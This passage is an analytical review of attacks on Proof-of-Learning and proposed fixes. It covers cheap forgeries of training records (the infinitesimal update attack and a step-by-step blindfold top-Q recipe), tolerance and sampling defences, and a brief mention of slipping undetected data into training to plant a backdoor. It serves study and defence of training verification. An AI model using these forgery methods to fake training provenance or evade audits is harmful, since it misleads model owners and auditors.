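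Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks on four types of GPU and showed that forging a record on the slowest, a Tesla T4, took less time than honest training on the fastest, a Tesla V100. This comparison of times does not show whether a record made on one GPU passes verification on another.

Same-machine testing would make the reported errors unrealistic, but it probably would not make forgery look easier than it is. Honest errors grow when the verifier uses different hardware, so the verifier must allow a larger δ. But the error in an Attack II record comes mostly from the gaps between checkpoints, which are the same on any machine, and hardware noise should add little when the gradients are close to zero. Testing on separate machines might therefore make it easier for a forged record to pass.

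Fang and colleagues also object that Zhang and colleagues assume a forger who knows δ, but they give the forger both δ and Q in their own threat model. Their stronger objection, based on unpublished experiments, is that Zhang and colleagues' attacks depend on having training data. The test with separate halves of CIFAR-10 shows that the forger does not need the owner's images, but because both halves came from the same collection, it does not show that the attack would work without any similar data. Fang and colleagues recommend that owners commit to their data and keep it private.

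### Is the forgery cheaper than training?

The two groups' estimates of the computation needed for Attack II differ by a factor of almost five. Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations per forged step, one for the update and three for each of 10 rounds of optimisation. Honest training needs one per step. By their count, forging a 78,000-step run therefore takes less computation than honest training as long as the forged record has fewer than 78,000/31, or about 2,516, steps.

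Fang and colleagues measure computation in units of one forward pass, which runs a batch through the model once. An honest training step takes 3 units, because working backwards through the model to get the gradient takes about twice as long as running it forwards. They timed Zhang and colleagues' released code and found that the second derivative took more than 20 times as long as the gradient, so they count it as 40 units. One round of optimisation then takes 43 units. With 10 rounds and one unit for interpolating the checkpoint, a forged step takes at least 431 units, about 144 times as many as an honest one. On this count, forging around 540 steps takes as much computation as honest training.

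The table applies both counts to all three datasets and compares them with the times that Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Dataset | Fewest forged steps that pass | Break-even at 31 gradients per step | Break-even at 431 units per step | Break-even in measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2,516 | 543 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,300 | 2,516 | 543 | 1,700 |
| ImageNet subset | 500 | 652 | 141 | 3,000 |

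If Fang and colleagues' count is right, Attack II always takes more computation than training, because the forger would pass the break-even point before reaching the minimum number of steps. But in the measured times, the attack was faster than training on all three datasets. Those times imply that a forged step took about 20 times as long as an honest one on CIFAR-10, 46 times as long on CIFAR-100 and 7 times as long on the ImageNet subset.

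Much of the disagreement is probably about how much computation the second derivative takes. In theory, it should take only a few times as many operations as the gradient, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' assumption. Real software can be much slower, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation depends on the algorithm. The number of rounds also matters. If a batch needs 20 rounds instead of 10, Zhang and colleagues' own method gives 61 gradients per step and a break-even point of about 1,280 steps, just below the minimum of 1,300 for CIFAR-100.

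Attack III should take far less computation than Attack II because one optimisation covers k batches. At k = 100, the theoretical break-even point rises to about 251,600 forged steps, but in the CIFAR-10 test it was only 6,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that 100 batches did not fit into the GPU's memory together, so they loaded them separately and lost most of the saving. Fang and colleagues also calculate that Attack III takes about 1/k as much computation as Attack II, at 431 units for a whole stretch. By either count, Attack III takes less computation than training over a wide range of record lengths, provided that the forger has enough memory.

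It is unclear whether Attack II or III can beat a verifier who sets k = 10 and uses a different machine, while using less total computation than training, because neither group reports a test that combines all these conditions. This matters less now because Fang and colleagues found that a forger could get the same near-zero updates by claiming a tiny learning rate, without altering any images.

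## How can a forged record cost almost nothing?

A training step moves the weights by a distance equal to the learning rate times the length of the gradient. Attack II makes this distance small by searching for images with a tiny gradient, which takes a lot of computation. But the prover writes the learning rate in the record, so a forger can make it as small as necessary without extra computation. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, uses this idea in its infinitesimal update attack. It also presents a second attack, blindfold top-Q, which exploits how the verifier chooses which steps to repeat.

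### The infinitesimal update attack

The forger draws random initial weights W₀ in the ordinary way, so they pass the verifier's test for a random start. The forger then places the remaining checkpoints at equal distances along the straight line from W₀ to the stolen weights W_T, and records a learning rate close to zero. Everything else in the record, including the training data, can be random.

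When the verifier loads one of these checkpoints and repeats the next k steps, the weights barely move. The next checkpoint in the record is also very close, so the verifier's result and the recorded one agree within δ. Let D be the distance from W₀ to W_T, n the number of checkpointing intervals, η the learning rate and G the length of the largest gradient. The error in each interval is at most

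kηG + D/n

The first term is the furthest the verifier's weights can move, and the second is the gap between neighbouring checkpoints. The forger can shrink the first by recording a smaller learning rate and the second by claiming more intervals.

Suppose that W₀ is one reference distance from a stolen ResNet-20, so D is about 71.4, and that the tolerance is 0.008 in units of d_ref. The gaps would be exactly 0.008 with 125 intervals, so the forger needs at least 126, which makes them about 0.0079 and leaves the weights a little room to move. A record of the usual length, with 78,000 steps and k = 100, has 780 intervals and gaps of about 0.0013. The 100 repeated steps can then move the weights by up to 0.0067 d_ref, or about 0.48. If the gradients have a length of about 8, as in Zhang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, any learning rate below 0.0006 keeps the movement within that limit.

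The forger therefore doesn't need a suspiciously small learning rate. Engineers often use 0.0001 to adapt a trained model. At that rate, the verifier's weights would move by up to 0.08 in each interval, close to the recorded change of 0.09. The two changes would generally point in unrelated directions, but the error would be at most 0.0024 d_ref, well within the tolerance.

A stricter tolerance does not help either, because the forger's error can be smaller than an honest prover's. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at k = 100, honest records of ResNet-20 had an error of 0.0333, about 26 times the forger's gap of 0.0013. With a checkpoint at every step, the honest error is about 0.001, while the gaps in a forged record of 78,000 steps are about 0.000013. Any single tolerance that accepts the honest record will also accept the forgery, so the forger does not need to know the tolerance δ.

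Fang and colleagues tested the attack on both image classifiers, with δ at 0.008 and a verifier who repeated every step. The errors were always far below the tolerance, and on CIFAR-100 they were less than a tenth of those from Attack II.

### How little computation it takes

Fang and colleagues count one forward pass for each checkpoint the forger places. An honest prover needs the equivalent of three forward passes per step, or 300 for an interval of 100 steps. For the whole record, the forger uses 780 forward passes and the honest prover uses the equivalent of 234,000, so the forgery takes about 0.3% of the computation. By the same count, Attack II takes 43,100 forward passes for a single interval.

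Even 0.3% is an overestimate, because it is based on counting about one operation per weight in a forward pass. An image classifier like ResNet-20 applies each weight at many positions in the image, so it needs about 40 million multiplications for one CIFAR-10 image, and there are 128 images in a batch. Placing a checkpoint takes about 270,000 multiplications, one for each weight. All 780 checkpoints take about 200 million, which a laptop can do in under a second. Honest training took 4,607 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The forger would probably spend longer saving the 0.8 gigabytes of checkpoints than computing them.

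A verifier who noticed that the checkpoints lie on a straight line could reject this record, but the forger can use any path with small enough gaps between checkpoints. Chang and colleagues describe a version in which the forger picks each checkpoint at random from points close to the previous one and nearer to the stolen weights. Their forger also uses real training data, so inspecting the data would reveal nothing wrong.

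Chang and colleagues describe a forger who replaces the training algorithm with one that gives almost the same output whatever the data. All the movement between checkpoints then has to pass as hardware noise. They assume that searching for suitable data takes more computation than running the training step. Under that assumption, they argue, a forger who makes the checkpoints first and uses real data has no other way to save computation. In 2024, they wrote that nobody had yet fixed the weakness.

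### The blindfold top-Q attack

The infinitesimal update attack works only if the verifier's tolerance is above zero. Blindfold top-Q would work even if the verifier demanded exact agreement, as long as the verifier repeats only the Q largest updates in each epoch, where an update is the change in the weights over one checkpointing interval. Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to detect in the largest updates, but Fang and colleagues showed that a forger can control which updates are the largest.

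The forger builds the record in three stages:

1. Place one checkpoint at the start of each epoch, evenly spaced on the line from W₀ to W_T.
2. From each of these checkpoints, train for kQ real steps with a large learning rate, and save the Q checkpoints that result.
3. Fill the rest of the epoch with checkpoints on a straight line from the last real one to the start of the next epoch, keeping each gap smaller than any of the real updates.

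The verifier ranks the updates by size and repeats only the Q largest, which pass because they are real, correctly computed training steps. The interpolated updates would usually fail, but the verifier never repeats them.

The real updates do not have to be very large. Suppose that each has length u and that an epoch contains s updates. The real ones can move the weights by at most Qu, and the next epoch starts D/E further along the line, where E is the number of epochs. The remaining s − Q updates therefore have to cover at most Qu + D/E. Each of them will be shorter than u if

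u > D / (E(s − 2Q))

With k = 10, an epoch of 390 steps has 39 updates. For Q = 5, D = 71.4 and E = 200, u only has to exceed about 0.012. A single step with a gradient of length 8 and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by 0.8. By this estimate, an ordinary learning rate should be enough, so a verifier who looks for unusually high ones would find nothing. The formula no longer guarantees success once Q reaches half of the updates in an epoch, because there may be too few interpolated updates to bring the weights back in small enough moves.

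Q of the s updates require real training, at 3k forward passes each, and Fang and colleagues again count one forward pass for placing each checkpoint. The average cost per update is

3kQ/s + 1

forward passes, compared with 3k for honest training. They call s the number of steps per epoch, but their derivation is correct only if s counts updates. The table applies the formula to a ResNet-20 record with k = 10, which has 7,800 updates.

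| Method | Forward passes per update | Whole record | Share of honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 30 | 234,000 | 100% |
| Infinitesimal update | 1 | 7,800 | 3.3% |
| Blindfold top-Q, Q = 1 | 1.8 | 13,800 | 5.9% |
| Blindfold top-Q, Q = 5 | 4.8 | 37,800 | 16.2% |

Interpolation accounts for 3.3 percentage points of each forged record's total, but in practice it takes almost no time. The rest is real training, which amounts to 2.6% of an honest run for Q = 1 and 12.8% for Q = 5. The verifier repeats exactly the same amount of training, so any change to Q or k that makes verification faster also makes this forgery faster.

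In Fang and colleagues' test, the forger made five real updates per epoch. A verifier who repeated the Q largest updates in each epoch found nothing wrong when Q was five or less, but found the invalid updates when Q was higher. Keeping Q secret would make the attack harder, but a forger can prepare for a higher value than the verifier is likely to use. Preparing for Q = 15 would take only about 42% of the computation of honest training.

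Random selection works much better against this attack. Nguyen and colleagues' scheme randomly picks which stretches of training to repeat only after the prover has committed to the checkpoints. In the example with Q = 5, 34 of the 39 updates in each epoch are false, so ten random draws would all hit real updates about once in a billion attempts. The draws have to stay hidden until the whole record is fixed. They warn that if the verifier reveals the draws one epoch at a time, a cheating prover who has seen the final draw can fake the rest of the run without risk.

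### Why a small error is weak evidence of training

The verifier checks only whether the difference between its own update and the logged one is within δ. In an honest record, the difference is small because both updates come from the same computation, while in the infinitesimal update attack it is small because both updates are short. The verifier cannot tell these cases apart. Two updates could even point in opposite directions and pass if each is shorter than δ/2. Measuring the difference relative to the length of the update would distinguish the two cases.

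Fang and colleagues prove that each step has a best tolerance, meaning the smallest one that accepts a chosen share of honest results, such as 99%. If the noise is continuous, the share of honest results within a given distance of their average rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as that distance grows from zero, so there is a smallest distance at which the share reaches 99%.

The proof gives no way to calculate that radius, which depends on the checkpoint, the settings and the hardware, but it helps explain why a fixed δ fails. The learning rate multiplies any rounding error in the gradient, so a step with a tiny learning rate should have very little noise. The best tolerance for the forger's steps would therefore be much smaller than 0.008, and the gaps between the checkpoints would probably exceed that smaller tolerance.

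### When checking some steps protects the whole record

Blindfold top-Q raises the separate problem of how a verifier can check part of a record and trust the rest. Fang and colleagues define a representative subset as one that must contain a bad update whenever the record contains one. An update is bad if ‖gᵢ − g′ᵢ‖ > δᵢ, where gᵢ is the logged update for interval i, g′ᵢ is the verifier's version and δᵢ is the tolerance. If every update in a representative subset passes, the rest of the record would pass too.

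They assume that a representative subset smaller than the whole record exists. This is trivially true for any particular record, because a bad update is a representative subset by itself, and if the record has no bad updates, any subset will do. It is hard to find the right subset without first repeating every step.

Top-Q checking fails because the verifier considers the size of each update separately, and the forger controls the sizes. Fang and colleagues argue that a reliable rule would have to account for how updates depend on one another, so that the verifier could infer from some updates whether others were correct. They leave finding such a rule for deep networks as an open problem, and nobody has found one.

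Random draws do not produce a representative subset either, since they may miss every bad update. They work well only when much of the record is false. Nguyen and colleagues consider a scientist who tampers with one stretch, for example to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers). The verifier would catch this only by drawing that stretch, and in their experiments it had a 1.5% to 12% chance of doing so.

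Even a perfect selection rule would not stop the infinitesimal update attack under a fixed tolerance δ. An update is defined as bad only if its error exceeds δ, and the attack produces no such updates.

### Failed attempts to use valid steps

Both attacks produce invalid records. Fang and colleagues also tried to forge valid records, in which real training steps lead from a new random start to the exact stolen weights, but every attempt failed.

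They first tested whether ordinary retraining might reach the same weights by chance. They trained several models with the same architecture, data and optimiser, changing only the initial weights and the data sampling, and measured 30 distances between pairs of finished models. The average distance was 71.5 for ResNet-20 and 58.1 for ResNet-50, while the weight vectors had lengths of about 55.5 and 44.6. Two perpendicular vectors of length 55.5 would be about 78 apart, so the finished ResNet-20 models were almost as far apart as unrelated vectors. A forger therefore has to use the stolen weights to guide the search.

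One approach is to reorder the real data. Earlier researchers tried to use reordering to connect two known sets of weights from the same training run, but this forger has to start from new random weights. Fang and colleagues tested single examples and found none that moved a new model closer to the stolen one. They took this as evidence that whole batches wouldn't either, because a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients.

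The result makes reordering look unpromising but does not rule it out. A step that moves slightly towards the target can still end farther from it if most of the movement is sideways. Averaging many examples cancels some of the sideways movement, so a batch could bring the model closer even though none of its examples does so alone. The test also covers only one step, and a valid path might have to move away from the stolen weights before it approaches them.

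The forger could also make up the data. The ideal synthetic dataset would be

D̂* = arg min ‖W_T − Ŵ(D̂)‖

where Ŵ(D̂) stands for the weights that result from training on the dataset D̂, and the minimum is over all possible datasets. Attack I had altered one batch to cover the whole distance in a single step. Fang and colleagues instead adjusted the data repeatedly during training. They alternated between changing the data to bring the model closer to the stolen one and training the model on the changed data with the usual loss.

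These two aims conflicted on both CIFAR datasets. When either the distance to the stolen weights or the training loss fell, the other often rose. Fang and colleagues thought this method was unlikely to get close enough to the stolen model, though they acknowledged that balancing the two aims differently might work better.

The closest attempt used an optimiser designed to approach the stolen weights, which chose, ten times per epoch, the combination of recent updates nearest to them. It still did not reach them, even though the test gave the forger an unrealistic advantage by using an optimiser that PoL's rules would not allow.

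### Why the cost of a valid forgery is still unknown

Fang and colleagues call the claim that PoL needs here the cheapness assumption. Let F be any algorithm that takes the data D and the stolen weights W_T and produces a valid record ending at W_T. Let P be a record that honest training produces with the same final weights, and C the cost of a record. The assumption is that

E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(P)]

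for every possible F. A single algorithm with a lower expected cost would disprove it, but nobody has found one. Proving it would mean ruling out every possible algorithm.

The main obstacle is the shape of the loss. In some simpler models, the loss has a single lowest point, and everyone who trains for long enough reaches the same weights. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and training can reach each of them by many paths. Nobody knows whether someone who already has one of these low points can find a new path to it with less computation than training takes.

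Fang and colleagues proved that any algorithm that forges records with much less computation than honest training must draw them from a small group that honest training rarely produces. Suppose that the computation for honest training has a standard deviation of 10% of its average, and that a forgery always takes half the average. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that at most 4% of honest runs would take as little computation as the forgery.

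This might help a verifier recognise them, but the result doesn't show what they would look like. It also treats the required computation as a property of the finished record, so it barely applies to a forger who finds an ordinary-looking record by a shortcut.

Chang and colleagues assume without proof that a forger cannot get from an honest start to the stolen weights with less computation than honest training, unless the training algorithm itself contains the stolen weights and moves towards them whatever the data. They reason that if a faster algorithm existed, honest developers would already be using it, and the forger could use it to train a model honestly. This argument is plausible for general improvements in training, but it does not cover a forger who follows the ordinary training rules and uses the stolen weights only to choose the data.

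## Can the scheme be repaired without cryptographic proofs?

The forgeries that work best exploit a fixed tolerance and a predictable choice of which steps the verifier repeats. Choosing the steps at random, after the prover has committed to the whole record, makes the choice much harder to exploit. The tolerance is a harder problem. Researchers have tried to tighten it, make it unnecessary, and find evidence of training that doesn't depend on it.

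### Tolerances that change with the update

Zhang and colleagues suggest a looser tolerance early in training and a tighter one late in training, because honest errors are larger early on while the errors in their forged records stay about the same throughout. They also point out that a forger can get around this by placing the later checkpoints closer together, which takes almost no extra computation in the infinitesimal update attack.

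A tolerance that depends on the update itself works better. Fang and colleagues propose that a stretch should pass only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the recorded change in the weights, g′ is the change the verifier gets by repeating the steps, and α is a constant. They reason that training succeeds in spite of hardware noise, so the noise can't often change an update's direction by much. An update that pointed the opposite way would make the model worse. They prove that a small enough α keeps the angle between g and g′ below any chosen limit. With α = 1, the rule requires an angle of less than 60 degrees, and the longer update must be less than twice as long as the shorter one.

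The table applies the rule to the forged ResNet-20 record with 780 intervals of 100 steps, where each recorded update has a length of about 0.09. It assumes that gradients have length 8 and that the verifier's update is perpendicular to the recorded one, since unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular when there are 270,000 weights. The last row shows a single honest step at a learning rate of 0.1. The fixed tolerance is 0.008 d_ref.

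| Record | Length of g | Length of g′ | Difference | Fixed tolerance | Relative tolerance, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.09 | 0.0008 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.0008 |
| Forged, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Honest single step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.8 |

All three pass under the fixed tolerance, but only the honest step passes under the relative one. A smaller learning rate no longer helps the forger, and neither do more checkpoints, because both shrink the tolerance along with the update.

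In Fang and colleagues' tests, the rule with α = 1 rejected both the infinitesimal update attack and Attack II. A small learning rate is not in itself a sign of fraud, and in all five runs the rule accepted an honest model trained at a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual.

They describe the rule as stopping all known attacks, but it can't stop the blindfold top-Q attack if the verifier still repeats only the largest updates. In that attack, the largest updates are real training, so they pass under any tolerance that accepts honest work.

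A forger who is willing to do some training could also get past the rule with α = 1. The forger could run ten real steps, then shift the resulting checkpoint towards the stolen weights by almost the length of the update. If each ten-step update has a length of 0.8, about 90 such shifts would cover the distance of 71.4, using 900 real steps, or 1.2% of honest training. With α = 0.1, the forger would need about 9,000 steps, or 11%. This is a rough estimate of an untested attack. Reaching the stolen weights exactly would be harder, because the last recorded updates would also have to point in roughly the same direction as real ones.

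A small α is therefore safer, but noise in honest training limits how small it can be. Nguyen and colleagues, who also measured error relative to movement, needed a tolerance as high as 0.84 in one case. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the best limit on the angle would depend on the machine and the software, as the best fixed tolerance does.

They also prove that if the verifier caps the share of forged steps it accepts, there is a largest tolerance that keeps within the cap. That tolerance may be smaller than the smallest one that accepts enough honest steps, in which case no tolerance meets both requirements. The verifier can't tell whether this is the case without knowing how forged steps are distributed, and the forger controls that distribution. Nobody has proved any rule optimal, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether a forger could get past even the optimal one.

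### Fixing the data and the date

PoL already includes data signatures and a timestamp. Jia and colleagues also favoured publishing the training data. Fang and colleagues consider this unnecessary, because a prover who has committed to every batch can send the data to the verifier through a secure channel if a dispute arises.

Without the commitment, a forger using Attack II could wait to see which stretches the verifier selects and alter only those batches. If the verifier repeats 2.6% of the steps, this would cut the forger's work by a factor of almost 40. The commitment doesn't hinder the infinitesimal update attack, which works with random data that the forger can commit to.

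Timestamping helps only to establish who had a record first. An owner with an earlier timestamp can win an ownership dispute even against a thief whose record passes every other check, but the timestamp gives no protection if the weights leak before the owner has timestamped the record. Timestamping also doesn't help a customer who hired someone to train a model, because a false record can have a valid timestamp.

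A stronger kind of commitment takes away some of the prover's choices. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the random seed for training from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable fingerprint. The dᵢ are the training examples, ∘ joins the fingerprints end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of one example completely changes both.

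This rules out the sorted initial weights that Attack II uses to start near the stolen model. It also makes it much harder to tailor examples to particular checkpoints, because the forger has to fix the examples before learning the initial weights. Choi and colleagues note that someone might find examples that produce a chosen update from almost any weights, but they know of no way to do so.

The prover can still try about four billion values of r to find convenient initial weights. The informal argument that this won't help is that a neural network computes the same function when its internal units are rearranged. A layer with 64 units has 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹, and training from random initial weights is equally likely to end in any of them, so a forger would need far too many attempts to match the order in the stolen model. The argument depends on the rearranged models being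 far apart, which they aren't in special cases, such as when all the weights end at zero.

The seed rule doesn't hinder a forger who accepts the starting weights it gives and then interpolates linearly to the stolen weights. It also requires the prover to have the data in advance. Choi and colleagues extend the rule to data that arrives in large batches, but it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training.

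### Removing the noise

If the verifier can reproduce every step exactly, the tolerance can be zero. The infinitesimal update attack and Attack II then fail, because both need the gaps between their checkpoints to fall within a nonzero tolerance.

Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by training in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding removes nearly all the differences between GPUs, but sometimes two GPUs get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. A single case is enough to make the two runs diverge. The trainer therefore logs which way to round results that fall near a boundary, and the auditor follows this log when repeating the training. The auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, fewer than one in ten million of those in the log.

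The auditor repeats the whole run and compares it with the trainer's using a Merkle tree, in which each entry at the bottom is the hash of a checkpoint and each entry above is the hash of the two below it. The top hash depends on every checkpoint, so if the two top hashes match, the runs are identical. If they don't, the auditor and trainer follow the first branch where they disagree at each level down the tree until they reach the first checkpoint that differs. For a record with 780 checkpoints, this takes about ten rounds. A judge with little computing power can then see who is right by repeating only the training steps between the previous checkpoint and that one. A trainer who refuses to reveal part of the tree loses the dispute.

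The method took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The log is the larger burden. For ResNet-50, it takes up 91 to 96 megabytes per training step after compression, about the size of a full copy of the model's 23 million weights. The 100-epoch run had about 78,000 steps, so the whole log would be more than 7 terabytes.

The log is much smaller for GPT-2, at 18 to 20 megabytes per step, because language models have many weights for each intermediate result. Srivastava and colleagues say this is less than 1/140 of what PoL would need, based on 2.78 gigabytes per checkpoint. But 117 million weights take up 0.47 gigabytes in 32-bit format, so their figure presumably includes other stored state. The log is about 25 times smaller than a checkpoint containing only the weights.

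The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the result. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can work out which values the auditor will correct, try different rounding choices, and keep the model that turns out best. Srivastava and colleagues consider the danger limited, partly because there are few corrections per step, but 25 corrections per step over 78,000 steps add up to almost two million choices. Their better argument is that each choice has a tiny effect. Differences between GPUs changed the final model much less than shuffling the data did, so a client who would accept any order of the data has little reason to worry about them. They leave the full effect of such manipulation to future work. In their tests, rounding to 27 bits removed the need for corrections, so an auditor could refuse to follow any log, but training took longer.

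Donaghy and colleagues' language model needs no rounding log, in exchange for its fivefold slowdown in training.

An auditor who checks by exact repetition has to redo the training, which takes more than 100% of the original computation, whereas a PoL verifier could check a record with 2.6%. Srivastava and colleagues call the approach optimistic because the client accepts the model and asks for an audit only if something looks wrong. The audit catches any false step as long as at least one auditor is honest, but a false record stands if nobody audits the run. The auditor also needs the data, the weights and a machine powerful enough to train the model. A company that keeps its weights secret can therefore limit the auditors to those it trusts.

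A verifier could save work by applying the exact comparison to a few randomly chosen stretches, but could then easily miss a single altered one.

Exact repetition also does not show who trained the model first. It forces a thief to produce a valid record, so protection against theft still depends on the unproven assumption that no one can do this with less computation than training the model takes.

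### Testing whether checkpoints have learned their data

Choi and colleagues set themselves a harder problem than PoL. They want to verify which data produced a model, even if the prover is willing to spend more computation on deception than on training. Their main idea is that a model briefly remembers the examples it has just seen. They measure this memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − L(d, W)

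where L(d, W) is the loss of the model with weights W on example d. Held-out data are examples that the trainer sets aside and never trains on. M is larger when the model does better on d than on comparable examples it has never seen. In honest training, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then slowly falls.

They tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the model had memorised each stretch of data most strongly at the checkpoint immediately after it. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a public family of language models whose developers published the exact order of the training data, and it was clearer in the larger models.

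A forger who places checkpoints along a straight line doesn't reproduce this pattern. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and then interpolated from there to a final checkpoint, choosing the points so that the loss on held-out data fell as smoothly as in real training. The interpolated checkpoints still failed the memorisation test when the verifier looked at only 1% of the data.

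The forger could briefly train each interpolated checkpoint on its claimed training data. Choi and colleagues expect this to cause unusually large changes in the weights, which the verifier might notice. The verifier also picks the 1% sample, so the forger would have to train on most of the claimed data, which would eliminate most of the computational savings.

A related test estimates how much of the claimed data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rose over the stretch for each held-out example and finds the value that 10% of them fall below. Skipped examples should behave like held-out data, so about 10% of them should also fall below that value. If only 1% of all the claimed examples fall below it, the trainer can have skipped at most about a tenth of the claimed data. In the GPT-2 tests, this estimate distinguished an honest stretch from one with as little as 5% of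 the data missing.

The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as training. The verifier calculates losses on four samples, each 1% the size of the data, and a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same example. The 1.3% doesn't include repeating any suspicious stretches. In the GPT-2 run, each stretch is one eighteenth of the training, so repeating one adds 5.6%.

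The tests are much weaker against data that the prover leaves out of the record, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text to one stretch of training, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, the memorisation test did not detect the addition. The weights changed by an unusual amount, however, and repeating the stretch exposed the addition. But a modest addition to a few stretches could escape both of these checks, and even a small one may be enough to plant a backdoor.

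Choi and colleagues say that their methods catch every known attack on PoL that works at scale, but they tested only splicing and interpolation. They relied on the seed rule to exclude the attacks that use altered images or sorted initial weights. They describe the whole protocol as a set of heuristics without a proof.

Memorisation also weakens towards the end of training as the learning rate falls, and Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always memorise recent data. The experiments cover only language models. Image classifiers such as those in the PoL tests see the same images hundreds of times, so they may need different tests. The verifier must also see the data, weights and code, which many companies would refuse to hand over.

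### Judging the checkpoints without the data

Some owners can't show their data to anyone, for example because it contains medical records. A scheme that Liu and colleagues published in 2023 therefore checks only the checkpoints. According to Chang and colleagues, it measures six statistical properties of the checkpoint series and compares them with those of honest training. One is the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which should be smaller in an honest record.

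Chang and colleagues defeated this scheme by constructing the training record backwards. The forger starts from the stolen weights and trains on mislabelled data, with an added penalty for distance from the initial weights. This gradually damages the model and moves it towards those initial weights. The forger then reverses the order of the checkpoints, so that the record seems to show a model improving.

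In a test with a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, the forged and honest records scored the same on five properties. On the sixth, the largest distance, the honest record scored 0.021 and the forged one 0.019, so the scheme ranked the forgery higher. The margin is small and comes from one setup. The test also gave the forger more information than Liu and colleagues had allowed, including the full training data and the random seed, and it saved checkpoints every five epochs instead of every epoch. But the forger can adjust the strength of the penalty and the number of checkpoints, so a property as simple as the largest distance is unlikely to be reliable.

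### Rebuilding the data from the checkpoints

Chang and colleagues then looked for a difference that would show up in every forgery that takes little compute. They divide the forgeries that existing checks miss into two classes. In algorithm manipulation, the forger lists real data but supplies a training program that ignores it or pulls the weights towards the stolen model. The infinitesimal update attack is in this class when the forger uses real data. In data fabrication, the forger claims to have used an ordinary program but has no realistic data that would produce the recorded checkpoints.

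For algorithm manipulation, they argue that forged checkpoints contain less information about the data. They measure this with mutual information, I(D; T), which is how much the checkpoints T reduce someone's uncertainty about the data D. Using the same model of hardware noise as Jia and colleagues, they derive

I(D; T) = Σ H(Uⱼ | Wⱼ₋₁)

where Uⱼ is the update that the program computes from checkpoint Wⱼ₋₁, and H is its entropy as the data vary. In honest training, different data give different updates, so the entropy is high. In the infinitesimal update attack, the update is almost zero whatever the data are, so the entropy is close to zero. They conclude that I(D; T) is always larger for honest training than for a manipulated program that takes less computation.

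This theorem relies on the assumptions that a forger can't easily find a faster training method or suitable data. Its derivation also has a gap, because it treats the entropy of an update plus noise as the sum of their separate entropies. These are not equal in general, even when the update and noise are independent. For example, two fair coins scored 0 or 1 have one bit of entropy each, but their total has only 1.5 bits. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the mutual information. This limit is enough to show that the infinitesimal update attack reveals almost nothing about the data, but it doesn't establish the comparison for every manipulated program.

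It is especially unclear whether entropy is lower when a program adds a pull towards the stolen weights. In a single training step, the pull is the same for every batch, and adding a constant to an update doesn't change its entropy. Entropy can differ only over several steps, as the pull shrinks the variation that earlier batches caused. Chang and colleagues assume that entropy is lower in this case but don't derive it.

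Calculating the mutual information directly would be impractical with so many weights, so their repair uses an indirect test. If the checkpoints contain a lot of information about the data, it should be possible to reconstruct something like the data from them. The verifier doesn't see the training data and works in three stages:

1. Check that the record is complete and that the initial weights look random, or have an ownership proof of their own.
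2. Create a small set of synthetic images. Pick a stretch of the record, train from its first checkpoint on the synthetic images using the prover's program, and adjust the images to bring the result closer to the recorded end of the stretch. Repeat this with other stretches.
3. Train several new models on the synthetic images alone and measure their accuracy on real test images.

If several people claim the model, the verifier accepts the record whose synthetic images give the highest accuracy. The second stage uses trajectory matching, a technique researchers developed to compress large training sets into small ones.

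Chang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three models, against seven forged records from four kinds of attack. The table gives the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the best forgery. The verifier chooses correctly only if this ratio is above 1.

| Dataset and model | 10 synthetic images | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
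| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| CIFAR-100, small network | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

The honest record beat every forgery when the synthetic sets were largest, but with 100 images or fewer, a forgery beat it in all but one case. The method also did better on the harder dataset, which is encouraging for larger models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 images, the paper gives a ratio of 1.30 in one table and 1.16 in another.

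The infinitesimal update attack was usually easy to detect, with ratios from 1.19 to 9.00 at the largest sizes. The hardest forgery to detect was usually training with a pull towards the stolen weights, which is also where the theorem is weakest. A ratio of 1.07 could mean an accuracy of 32% for the honest record and 30% for the forgery. Each accuracy is an average over only three models, so a two-point gap is a narrow margin for deciding who owns a valuable model.

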